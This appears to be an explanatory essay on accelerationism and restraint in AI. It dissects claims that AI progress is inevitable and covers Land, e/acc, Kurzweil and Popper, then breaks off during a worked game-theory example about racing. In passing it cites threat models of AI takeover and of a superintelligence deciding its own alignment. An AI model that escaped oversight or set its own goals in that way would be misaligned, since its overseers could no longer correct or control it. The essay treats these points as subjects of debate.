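# Accelerationism and restraint in AI development: claims of inevitability and whether technology can be steered

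## The two positions and what "inevitable" can mean

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), accelerationism is the view that technological progress, especially in AI, should go as fast as possible, and that efforts to slow it are harmful or futile. Its opponents favour restraint, meaning a deliberate choice to develop a technology more slowly, later, in part or not at all. The two sides disagree about pace rather than about how powerful AI will become. Both include people who expect machines to outthink humanity within a few years. People who don't expect this can also want companies to speed up, for the sake of economic growth, or to slow down, to protect jobs.

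Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. The frontier changes as new models are released. At the start of December 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in *AI #197*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Many people expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. If every round is faster than the one before, the result is what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

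### The range of positions

People at one end, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, want governments to remove every barrier. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote him dismissing pessimists about technology as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", the latter being chief executives who hope regulation will keep out new competitors. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, is also at this end.

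Others would build fast and add safeguards. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea. M. G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, counted the proposal among the structures that could in effect slow the frontier down, so this position is hard to separate from the next. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates them by whether the growth of capabilities slows. A company that holds back a finished model for six months of testing delays its release without slowing the growth of what its models can do.

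Pacing means slowing that growth, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his proposals for American law include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Pacing could mean limiting how much computing power companies use, or how much they use AI to automate AI research.

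Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), goes further. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The most restrictive position is to prohibit superintelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

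These positions overlap. The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted as a slowdown any halt to a category of work until people can be confident that it is safe. She added that the halt would never end for a system that is unsafe by nature, which makes such a pause equivalent to a prohibition. A person who wants speed can also support pacing. The essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defended it under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

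### Five claims in one word

Talk of inevitability turns up all along this range. In January 2026 Amodei himself described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay from which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* published extracts. Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean any of five things:

1. The completion claim: people will eventually build whatever it is possible to build.
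2. The date claim: they will build it soon.
3. The route claim: today's methods and today's companies will get there.
4. The effects claim: once the technology exists, its consequences are fixed.
5. The pace claim: nobody can change how fast it comes.

Anyone who believes that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 also believes that it will arrive. Apart from overlaps like this, the claims are independent, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

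The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) states a careful form of the completion claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, where "possible" means consistent with physical law and material constraints. Bostrom takes the idea seriously because, he argues, neglect tends not to last. A capability that nobody funds may still arrive by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

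Bostrom also gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would never achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence while science flourished in every other field would be an example. No observation by any given date can refute the conjecture, because a technology nobody has built yet may still be built later. Historical examples of long abstention can only make a permanent exception seem more or less likely.

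The proviso concerns research as a whole, which hardly anyone in the AI debate proposes to end. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), called a general stop to technological development unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He did favour forgoing some specific technologies, such as laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium that could make weapons-grade material easier to produce.

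The conjecture does not settle how soon a technology will arrive. If superintelligence is possible, the conjecture holds whether a company builds it in 2028 or governments hold it back for thirty years and somebody builds it in 2058. Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* each year that someone builds superintelligence. The chance that it has arrived after *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 20 per cent, arrival becomes more likely than not after a little over three years; with *p* at 2 per cent, that takes about 34 years. The chance of eventual arrival tends to 100 per cent in both cases, and the whole disagreement between accelerationists and advocates of pacing is over this difference in timing. Bostrom likewise concluded in 2019 that even if every technology people can develop is bound to come, it can matter a great deal when each one comes and in what order. He prefers a policy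 of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

The claim about dates is far easier to refute, because the date can pass without the prediction coming true. Fisher and Severini recount that in the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Evidence can also count against a date in advance. For superintelligence, such evidence would be a sign that progress in AI research is becoming more expensive faster than AI is making researchers more productive. Observers disagree about whether this is happening. The technologist Ramez Naam points out that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. On the other side, METR, which measures AI capabilities, guesses that AI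 accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Even Mowshowitz, who calls it a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in that year below one half.

Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think it certain that AI will transform society, from "weak" ones, who think it likely. Trend lines can support only the weak version. Doubters blur the difference between a technology that will not come soon and one that will never come. In a shorter 2009 chapter also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom asked them which they meant, and whether they would still say "never" over two hundred years, or ten thousand.

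A plateau in the present kind of model would refute the route claim, as would the arrival of superintelligence from some other method or builder. Several of the boldest forecasters never made the claim. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that one could be surer of the coming "singularity", a transformation beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, than of the technical process behind it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects each single technology to level off and a successor to take over. The route claim helps advocates of restraint more than accelerationists, because if superintelligence can come only from a few companies with enormous data centres, regulators know which companies to monitor.

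A single capability whose effects differed, or would have differed, under different arrangements is enough to refute the effects claim. Bostrom argued in 2009 that obtaining a capability does not determine how it is used, or whether it is used at all, and that the results depend on law, culture, individual choices and luck. Nuclear weapons support him up to a point. Nobody has detonated one in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties. But he also imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, physics would have shaped the outcome far more than treaties. The effects claim may therefore be true of some technologies and false of others, so anyone who makes it about superintelligence needs an argument specific to superintelligence.

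Taken literally, the pace claim is already false, because a company can change its own pace. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data.) Amodei said that smaller-scale research would continue and make up part of the delay, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). People usually mean the narrower claim that no one can change the pace of the whole field, because rivals will fill any gap left by a company that slows down.

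That is a statement about a coordination problem, a situation in which everyone would gain by acting together but each has reason not to act alone. Two AI companies may both prefer a world in which each spends an extra year on testing to one in which neither does. But a company that waits by itself loses customers and staff, and the danger remains. Such problems are hard, but some can be solved. ChinaTalk's estimates also suggest that slowing the leader would slow its rivals to some extent. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. A deliberate slowdown of the whole field would refute the narrower claim about pace. Grace lists many other valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including human cloning.

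Grace also suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that cannot last for ever as no delay. She says this is "very possibly" unfair to them, but it may explain why the pace claim feels stronger than it is. Whether or not people reason this way, the pace claim does not follow from the completion claim. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, and even if Anthropic or OpenAI is certain to build it, restraint is not necessarily futile. Anyone who argues that it is futile has to show either that the pace cannot change, which is the pace claim, or that changing it would make no difference to the outcome, which is close to the effects claim.

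### Noah Smith's essay

The economist Noah Smith makes most of these claims in a November 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion. He considers the debate about recursive self-improvement a poor use of attention, though he does not cheer AI on. If an intelligence explosion is possible, he argues, it will happen, and there is probably "not much we can do to affect how it all shakes out". He thinks pacing would at most delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt to AI progress could prevent it, and here he follows Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation's competitive advantage is so great that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Smith is a little more hopeful than Vinge, because he thinks sufficiently frightened people could bring about a slowdown, though never a halt.

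| Claim | Does Smith make it? | Does his case against pacing need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Yes, for an intelligence explosion, if one is possible | Yes |
| Date | Yes: AI superhuman in most domains within "a fairly small number of years" | Yes, or the delay would not be short |
| Route | Largely: he thinks the current type of AI can master even robotics | No |
| Effects | Yes, once an explosion begins | Yes |
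| Pace | No, he grants that a slowdown is possible | No, only that a complete halt is impossible |

Smith's case that a slowdown would matter little depends on the date claim more than it may seem to. Halving the speed of progress doubles the time that remains, so with two years to go, it adds two years. For somebody who expects an explosion in 2058, the same policy adds more than thirty, which Smith could hardly call "small potatoes". The case also assumes that progress slows only by half. At a tenth of the present speed, two years become twenty. Smith accepts that progress could be slowed but not halted, which leaves a wide range of speeds between half and zero.

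The rest of Smith's argument depends on the effects claim. He holds that alignment research would fall behind once progress became explosive. Even if the understanding of alignment exploded as well, he adds, the superintelligent AI would be doing that research and would decide on its own alignment. He may well be right about research during an explosion, but pacing adds time before one, and people might use that time to settle which goals and forms of oversight the first self-improving systems start with. Smith's conclusion follows only if nothing from that period carries over. He could reply that researchers cannot test their methods on systems that do not exist yet, or that a system that rewrites itself may discard its original goals. These objections are serious, but they are technical conjectures about alignment, and the premise that an explosion is bound to come does not support them.

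Smith has also changed how he uses the term "intelligence explosion". In a Noahpinion post of July 2026, he wrote that not much had changed "since we entered the intelligence explosion", and that people still drove to work and collected their pay. By November he was unsure whether such an explosion was possible, and he doubted that anyone could distinguish it from the rapid progress already under way. If the July description was correct, an intelligence explosion can begin without determining much of what follows.

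### From 2000 to November 2026

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up certain lines of research. Bostrom circulated his conjecture in 2007 and published it in 2009. The e/acc movement formed in 2022, and Grace's essay appeared that December. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause, and in late May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many leading researchers. On 19 August 2026 Siegler compared the state of the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, though there was no formal agreement to slow down. Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. By 14 September several chief executives were calling for a slowdown and China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according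 to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* noted that in late November OpenAI published figures on improvements in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same. On 24 November Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the measure might be key to coordinating a slowdown. On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, and a few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human beings.

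## The claim that progress is a law of nature or of markets

Many accelerationists believe that technological progress follows from something deeper than anyone's decisions, such as the nature of capital, the laws of thermodynamics or a long exponential trend. This is a stronger claim than saying that rivals will build AI if a cautious company does not, because it implies that progress would continue even if every rival agreed to wait. The idea came out of radical philosophy and took about thirty years to spread from an English university to Silicon Valley's investors and engineers.

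### From Nick Land to Marc Andreessen

The English philosopher Nick Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In "Meltdown", a talk he gave in the spring of 1994, he said that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth and that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". A year earlier he had described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a *New Yorker* article, recounts this history and dates the word "accelerationism" to 2008, when the critic Benjamin Noys coined it for Land's vision. According to an essay in the art journal e-flux, Noys instead had in mind French thinkers of the 1970s, among them Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who hoped to break capitalism by pushing it past its own limits.

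Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains acceleration in terms of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature within a narrow range, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies change. Land thinks that commerce and industry form a positive feedback circuit, in which trade pays for machines, machines make more goods to trade, and each round is larger than the last. On his account, nobody has to intend this, and the circuit has no purpose except its own growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. As a writer in Epoch Magazine observes, Land does not deny that empires, banks and laws exist, but he treats them as surface effects of the circuit. Land also argues that deliberation is slow, so if events speed up while institutions do not, the moment for a decision passes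 before anyone has made it, which he compares to brake failure.

A positive feedback loop does not always run away. In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions, yet operators hold the reaction steady with control rods. This works because a small share of the neutrons, under one per cent, emerges later than the rest, often by several seconds, which slows the reaction enough for the rods to control it. Land could answer that markets have no equivalent of control rods, or that governments are too slow to use one. But that would be a claim about particular institutions at a particular time, which evidence could refute. An advocate of pacing could even use it, since slowing a process gives people longer to respond.

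Land also defines capital in a way that protects his thesis from counterexamples. In his view, anything that consistently feeds acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". If a socialist state built the world's fastest computers, its planning ministry would count as capital. The claim that only capital accelerates history is then true whatever happens, so it cannot help anyone judge whether a given law would slow AI research.

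He was arguing there against Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who had tried to found a left-wing accelerationism. In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, Srnicek and Williams (2013) wanted both to speed up technology and to steer it. They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Under capitalism, they argued, people move fast within fixed limits, and they get patent wars and slightly better gadgets instead of space travel and shorter working hours. They called for economic planning with modern modelling tools and gave the example of Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to manage an economy with computers, though they admitted that it had failed. They thought technology was necessary for their aims but not sufficient without political action, and they expected people to redesign today's platforms for other ends. A person can therefore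 want speed without believing that anything about the outcome is inevitable. An essay in e-flux (2025) attributes the movement's decline to a lack of critical engagement with technology, which left it with little more than the reverse of the left's technophobia.

Effective accelerationism took more from Land than from the left. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022 in a post he admits was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. In July 2022, Jezos's newsletter published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which replaced Land's philosophy with a "physics-first" argument. In October 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) brought similar ideas to a wider public and listed both Jezos and Land among its "patron saints".

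Andreessen borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" and reversed its meaning. Land describes a machine that uses people until it no longer needs them, while Andreessen writes that it "works for us" and that people "will always be the masters of technology". His evidence is that markets have made people richer for centuries. That is good evidence about the past, but it doesn't show who would be in charge once machines can run companies.

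### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos argues that when energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In his account, life is one result of this process, evolution is a special case of it, and intelligence is a faster form of it. He describes companies and states as larger organisms made up of many agents, and capitalism as the intelligence that allocates resources among them. He concludes that regulation holds civilisation back because it reduces the variety that keeps the whole system adaptable.

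For the physics he relies on Jeremy England, who studies how matter organises itself when an outside source of energy drives it. England's bound, from *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), starts from a result by Gavin Crooks. A microscopic process that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as exactly the same process run backwards, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. England extended this from single microscopic paths to large changes of state, such as one bacterium becoming two, and obtained

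*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln(*p*/*r*)

Here *Q* is the average heat released, Δ*S* is the change in the system's own entropy (in units of *k*), *p* is the probability that the change happens within a given time, and *r* is the probability that the system reverses it within the same time. The harder a change is to reverse, the more heat and entropy it must produce. Suppose a molecule is 1,000 times more likely to copy itself than to reverse the copying. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so heat and entropy must total at least 6.9 units. A molecule that produces 7 units and one that produces 700 both satisfy the bound, so the bound excludes some processes but doesn't determine which of the others will happen.

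Jezos writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter turns more free energy into entropy. The exponential in the physics compares a process with its reversal, but his claim needs a comparison between different futures. England studied that comparison in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). Where a system ends up depends partly on the energy it absorbs and dissipates along the way, but also on the energy of the final state and how easily the system can reach it. England proposed that, under some conditions, driven matter tends towards states that took a lot of dissipation to reach. This hypothesis about some physical systems does not establish a ranking of all possible futures.

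These laws also don't determine how fast anything happens. At ordinary pressures graphite is more stable than diamond, yet diamonds last for billions of years because their atoms cannot easily rearrange. A decade-long pause by AI companies would break no law of thermodynamics. Dissipation is also a poor measure of what Jezos values, such as intelligence. A forest fire turns free energy into heat much faster than the forest did, but that doesn't make the fire more intelligent.

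The step to evolution has a similar weakness. Living things obey thermodynamics, but selection does not always favour organisms that use more energy or are more intelligent. Fish that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes, which use a lot of energy, and bacteria have thrived for more than three billion years without brains. Jezos also tells readers not to fear unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them, but he gives no evidence for this. If consciousness uses energy and adds nothing to performance, selection would tend to remove it.

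### Markets, variance and regulation

In comparing markets to minds, Andreessen relies heavily on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no planner could collect. But prices reflect the costs that buyers and sellers bear, so the price of an AI product may not reflect the risks its maker takes with the lives of people who are not its customers. Andreessen also leaves out harm when he cites William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the economic value that their technology creates. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. The estimate describes how the gains from innovation are divided, but it does not show that every innovation is a gain, and the dispute over AI is about possible harm.

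O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find the accelerationists' faith in markets more worrying than their faith in technology. Their complaint that e/acc would manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system is weak, because an old institution can still work. Their stronger argument is that competition and profit give AI companies incentives that conflict with safety.

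Jezos gets from markets to regulation by way of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. (He is not the Fisher of Fisher and Severini.) In its modern form, for one generation, it is

Δ*w̄* = *V* / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the mean fitness of a population, meaning the average number of surviving offspring, and Δ*w̄* is the gain in mean fitness that selection causes. *V* is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. Take a population in which half the organisms leave 1.2 offspring each and half leave 0.8, and in which offspring exactly resemble their parents. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.04, so the gain should be 0.04 / 1 = 0.04. Counting the offspring confirms it. The fitter type makes up 60 per cent of the next generation, whose mean fitness is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. Without variance there would be no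 gain, and to that extent Jezos is right that adaptation needs variety.

He leaves out a consequence of the same example. As the fitter type spreads, the variance shrinks to 0.0384 after one generation and eventually to zero, when mean fitness stops rising at 1.2. Selection therefore removes the variation it needs to raise mean fitness. Similarly, a market loses variety when one company drives out the others, and a competition authority that blocks a merger can preserve variety that the market would have lost.

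Several of the theorem's conditions fail for companies and technologies. Companies change by copying rivals, hiring away their staff and deliberately redesigning products, rather than by having offspring that inherit their traits, so which ideas spread has little to do with which companies survive. Fisher's equation also covers only the effect of selection, not changes in the environment, and much of a company's environment is other companies. If every AI laboratory doubles its spending on computing power to keep up, each may end with the market share it had before. Fitness also means only success in reproducing, so if a company gains customers by skipping safety tests, selection spreads that practice.

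A version of the theorem for markets avoids some of these problems. If companies with lower costs gain market share in proportion to their advantage, the industry's average cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance in costs between companies. This is a real argument for competition, but it applies only to costs that companies pay, and the danger from an unsafe AI model falls mostly on other people.

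Whether a regulation destroys useful variety depends on what it requires. A rule that every frontier model must pass the same safety test eliminates untested models but leaves companies free to differ in other ways. A licence so expensive that only three companies can afford it would do much more damage, and accelerationists are right to worry about such rules.

Jezos also has an objection to regulation that does not depend on Fisher. He argues that societies are chaotic, that officials see only part of them, and that any model simple enough for a human to understand is too crude to steer them. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) draws on the work of the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam to reach a similar conclusion, that as civilisation grows more complex, hierarchies give way to networks, which are harder to control. Central planners have often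 failed for reasons like these. But control does not always require a detailed model. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. Srnicek and Williams accept that nobody can predict the precise result of a political action, but argue that people can estimate the likely range of results and adjust as they go. And if a society is too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of regulation, Jezos cannot predict that it will produce "greater and smarter civilizations" without regulation.

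### Trends as laws

Other accelerationists worry less about the mechanism and point to the curve. As Fisher and Severini recount, Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that three things would carry humanity to the singularity: constant acceleration in technology, an eventual intelligence explosion, and people's desire for competitive advantage. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the future it would bring "unstoppable", though by November 2026 he was proposing limits on superintelligence himself. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles about every two years.)

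Ray Kurzweil turned the trend into a "Law of Accelerating Returns". Under this law, each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau, but its successor's curve is steeper, and the successive curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and expects it to merge human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

Whether a series of S-curves adds up to exponential progress depends on how soon each technology follows the last. Suppose that each technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off. If each takes ten years, five of them improve performance 100,000-fold in fifty years. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the same improvement takes 310 years. Both histories consist of S-curves, so the existence of S-curves is not evidence for one over the other.

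Somebody also has to pay for the successors. Fisher and Severini cite 2020 research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a society would have to double its research effort in that time to keep progress at the same rate. Moore's law lasted as long as it did because companies kept spending more on it, though from outside it looks like a property of microchips. Kurzweil could reply that AI will soon supply all the extra researchers anyone needs. He may be right, but his forecast would then depend on what AI can do for research, and the long historical curve would add little support.

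Theodore Modis, whose data on complexity Kurzweil used, is Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis thinks the supposed exponential is the middle of one large S-curve, because anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. Early data can hardly settle this. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. It is still 99 per cent of its original value at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and 90 per cent at 10 per cent. With slightly noisy measurements, this is easy to mistake for an exponential.

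Modis has also misjudged a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to figures on internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional rather than scientific. But the case suited his method, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100 per cent, and he still set the ceiling at least 20 points too low. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for technology as a whole, or whether there is one. His mistake does not prove Kurzweil right, because internet use could not have grown exponentially for long either.

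Critics of accelerationism extrapolate as well. O'Neill and colleagues reject technological determinism, the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Yet they calculate that if the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, AI systems will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years, though they caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a slightly different measure, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, AI systems would be about 25 million times as capable after six years. Because its speed can change this much, the trend is useful evidence about the next year or two but a poor basis for claiming that progress is inevitable.

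### Popper's objection

The systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of historicism, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. He also argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

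However, one can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. A drug company with a hundred candidate medicines may be confident that some will work without knowing which. Vinge's confidence in the singularity was of this kind. Popper allowed for such cases and did not deny that economists could predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions. His argument is therefore strong against anyone who claims to know the route to superintelligence or its date, but much weaker against the claim that somebody will eventually build it.

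Popper's distinction between laws and trends, in the same book, is a stronger objection to Kurzweil. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. The conditions behind progress in AI include investment, chips, electricity and legal permission, and people can change all of them. Popper's argument also counts against a pessimist who claims to know the year in which AI will destroy humanity. But caution does not require that sort of knowledge, just as people insure their houses without predicting a fire.

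Andreessen ends his manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined". The quotation closely resembles a passage by Popper. It is an odd ending for a manifesto in which Andreessen promises to fulfil the Law of Accelerating Returns.

### If nobody can stop it, why campaign?

Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and says its purpose is to ensure that Kurzweil's law comes true, but a law of nature would hold without deliberate effort. He also complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed fission". In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and the United States never built them. If Andreessen is right about the reason, opponents held back a major technology for half a century, and he expects them to try the same with nuclear fusion.

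An accelerationist can reply that the outcome is fixed but its timing is not, so campaigning brings the benefits sooner. Marx similarly wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten the birth pangs. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that nobody can change the pace, and if campaigns can speed up development, they can also slow it down.

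Someone closer to Land might say that the campaign is part of the process, and that capital advances by recruiting people such as Andreessen. But then the campaign for a pause must also be part of the process, and nobody can tell from the theory which campaign will win.

Land mostly avoids the problem. In Monica Sobchak's October 2025 interview, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he says, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." This position is consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to oppose a pause. If nobody can control the process, a pause cannot slow it, and campaigning for one is at worst a waste of the campaigners' time.

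### From "will" to "should"

Jezos asks his readers to follow the "will of the universe". A reader responded in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor tells her it is the will of the universe that her body return its nutrients to the ecosystem, and explains in detail how nitrogen mineralisation works. Everything he says about nitrogen may be correct, but it gives her no reason to die. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that facts about what happens cannot establish what people ought to do without some premise about what is valuable.

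Accelerationists do have such premises, but they disagree about them. Jezos wants more intelligence in the universe and has no particular attachment to its biological form. Andreessen wants abundance for human beings, and his charge that slowing AI would cost lives is an ordinary moral argument that does not depend on thermodynamics. If machines spread through the galaxy after humanity died out, that could count as success by Jezos's stated principle but would be a disaster by Andreessen's. Physics cannot show which principle is right. According to The New Atlantis, Jezos and his e/acc co-founder Bayeslord have also repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, which makes sense only if people can affect how AI turns out.

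Land does not present the process as good for anyone. He told Sobchak that acceleration "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes a party in San Francisco in early 2026 where the musician Grimes asked him whether AI would simply eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that this was more beautiful. Even if he is right, the fact that people will later approve of an outcome is no reason to approve of it now, especially if the AI that brings it about also persuades them.

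## The claim that someone else will build it anyway

A person can reject every supposed law of progress and still believe that competition makes restraint futile, because a company or country that held back would only leave the technology to a rival. Amodei made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. If one company does not build powerful AI, he wrote, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

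This race argument has three premises: somebody else can build the technology at nearly the same time, these rivals will carry on even if you stop, and coming second to them would be worse than the extra risk you create by racing. Many people who make the argument defend only the first two. But even if a rival is certain to build a dangerous machine, you have no reason to build one too unless losing to that rival is worse than the added danger.

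### What one developer's decision changes

Some people say that stopping would change nothing. Others say that it would change who builds the technology, or when, for the worse. If stopping would change nothing, then racing would do the world no good, and a company's only reasons to race would be its own profits and prestige.

Most AI leaders think it matters who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the odds of disaster aren't fixed, but depend on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their models. He also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, the industry would be more dangerous without Anthropic.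 But then Anthropic's decisions make a difference, and it has to weigh the harm of leaving the work to a less careful builder against the benefit of AI being built later.

A leading developer makes a technology arrive sooner in two ways. It builds the technology before the next developer would have, and it helps the others move faster by showing them what works. Amodei accepts the second point, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

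The top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, roughly estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese laboratories make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk adds that followers can buy training data months later at a fraction of the price and copy methods that others have already paid to prove.

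If these figures are right and all American work stopped, each new level of capability would eventually arrive 13 or 14 months later. The delay would be shorter at first, because American models and papers already in circulation would still help. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) estimates that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But gaining the time this way would leave a Chinese laboratory leading the field. If only one American company stopped, the world would probably gain much less time, since other American companies are close behind it.

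### A worked example

Suppose two developers (companies or countries) each decide once whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. If both pause, each gets 50. If only one races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each loses *C*. Otherwise the racer gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both race, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, and otherwise each gets 45. The numbers are invented, but they show what the race argument depends on.

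If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 50 and racing is worth, on average, 0.8 × 100 − 0.2*C*, or 80 − 0.2*C*, so racing is better only when *C* is below 150. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*C*, or 8 − 0.2*C*, and racing is worth 0.7 × 45 − 0.3*C*, or 31.5 − 0.3*C*. Racing is then better only when *C* is below 235.

| Cost of disaster | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Best choice |
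|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 100 | 50 / 60 | −12 / 1.5 | Always race |
| *C* = 200 | 50 / 40 | −32 / −28.5 | Do what the rival does |
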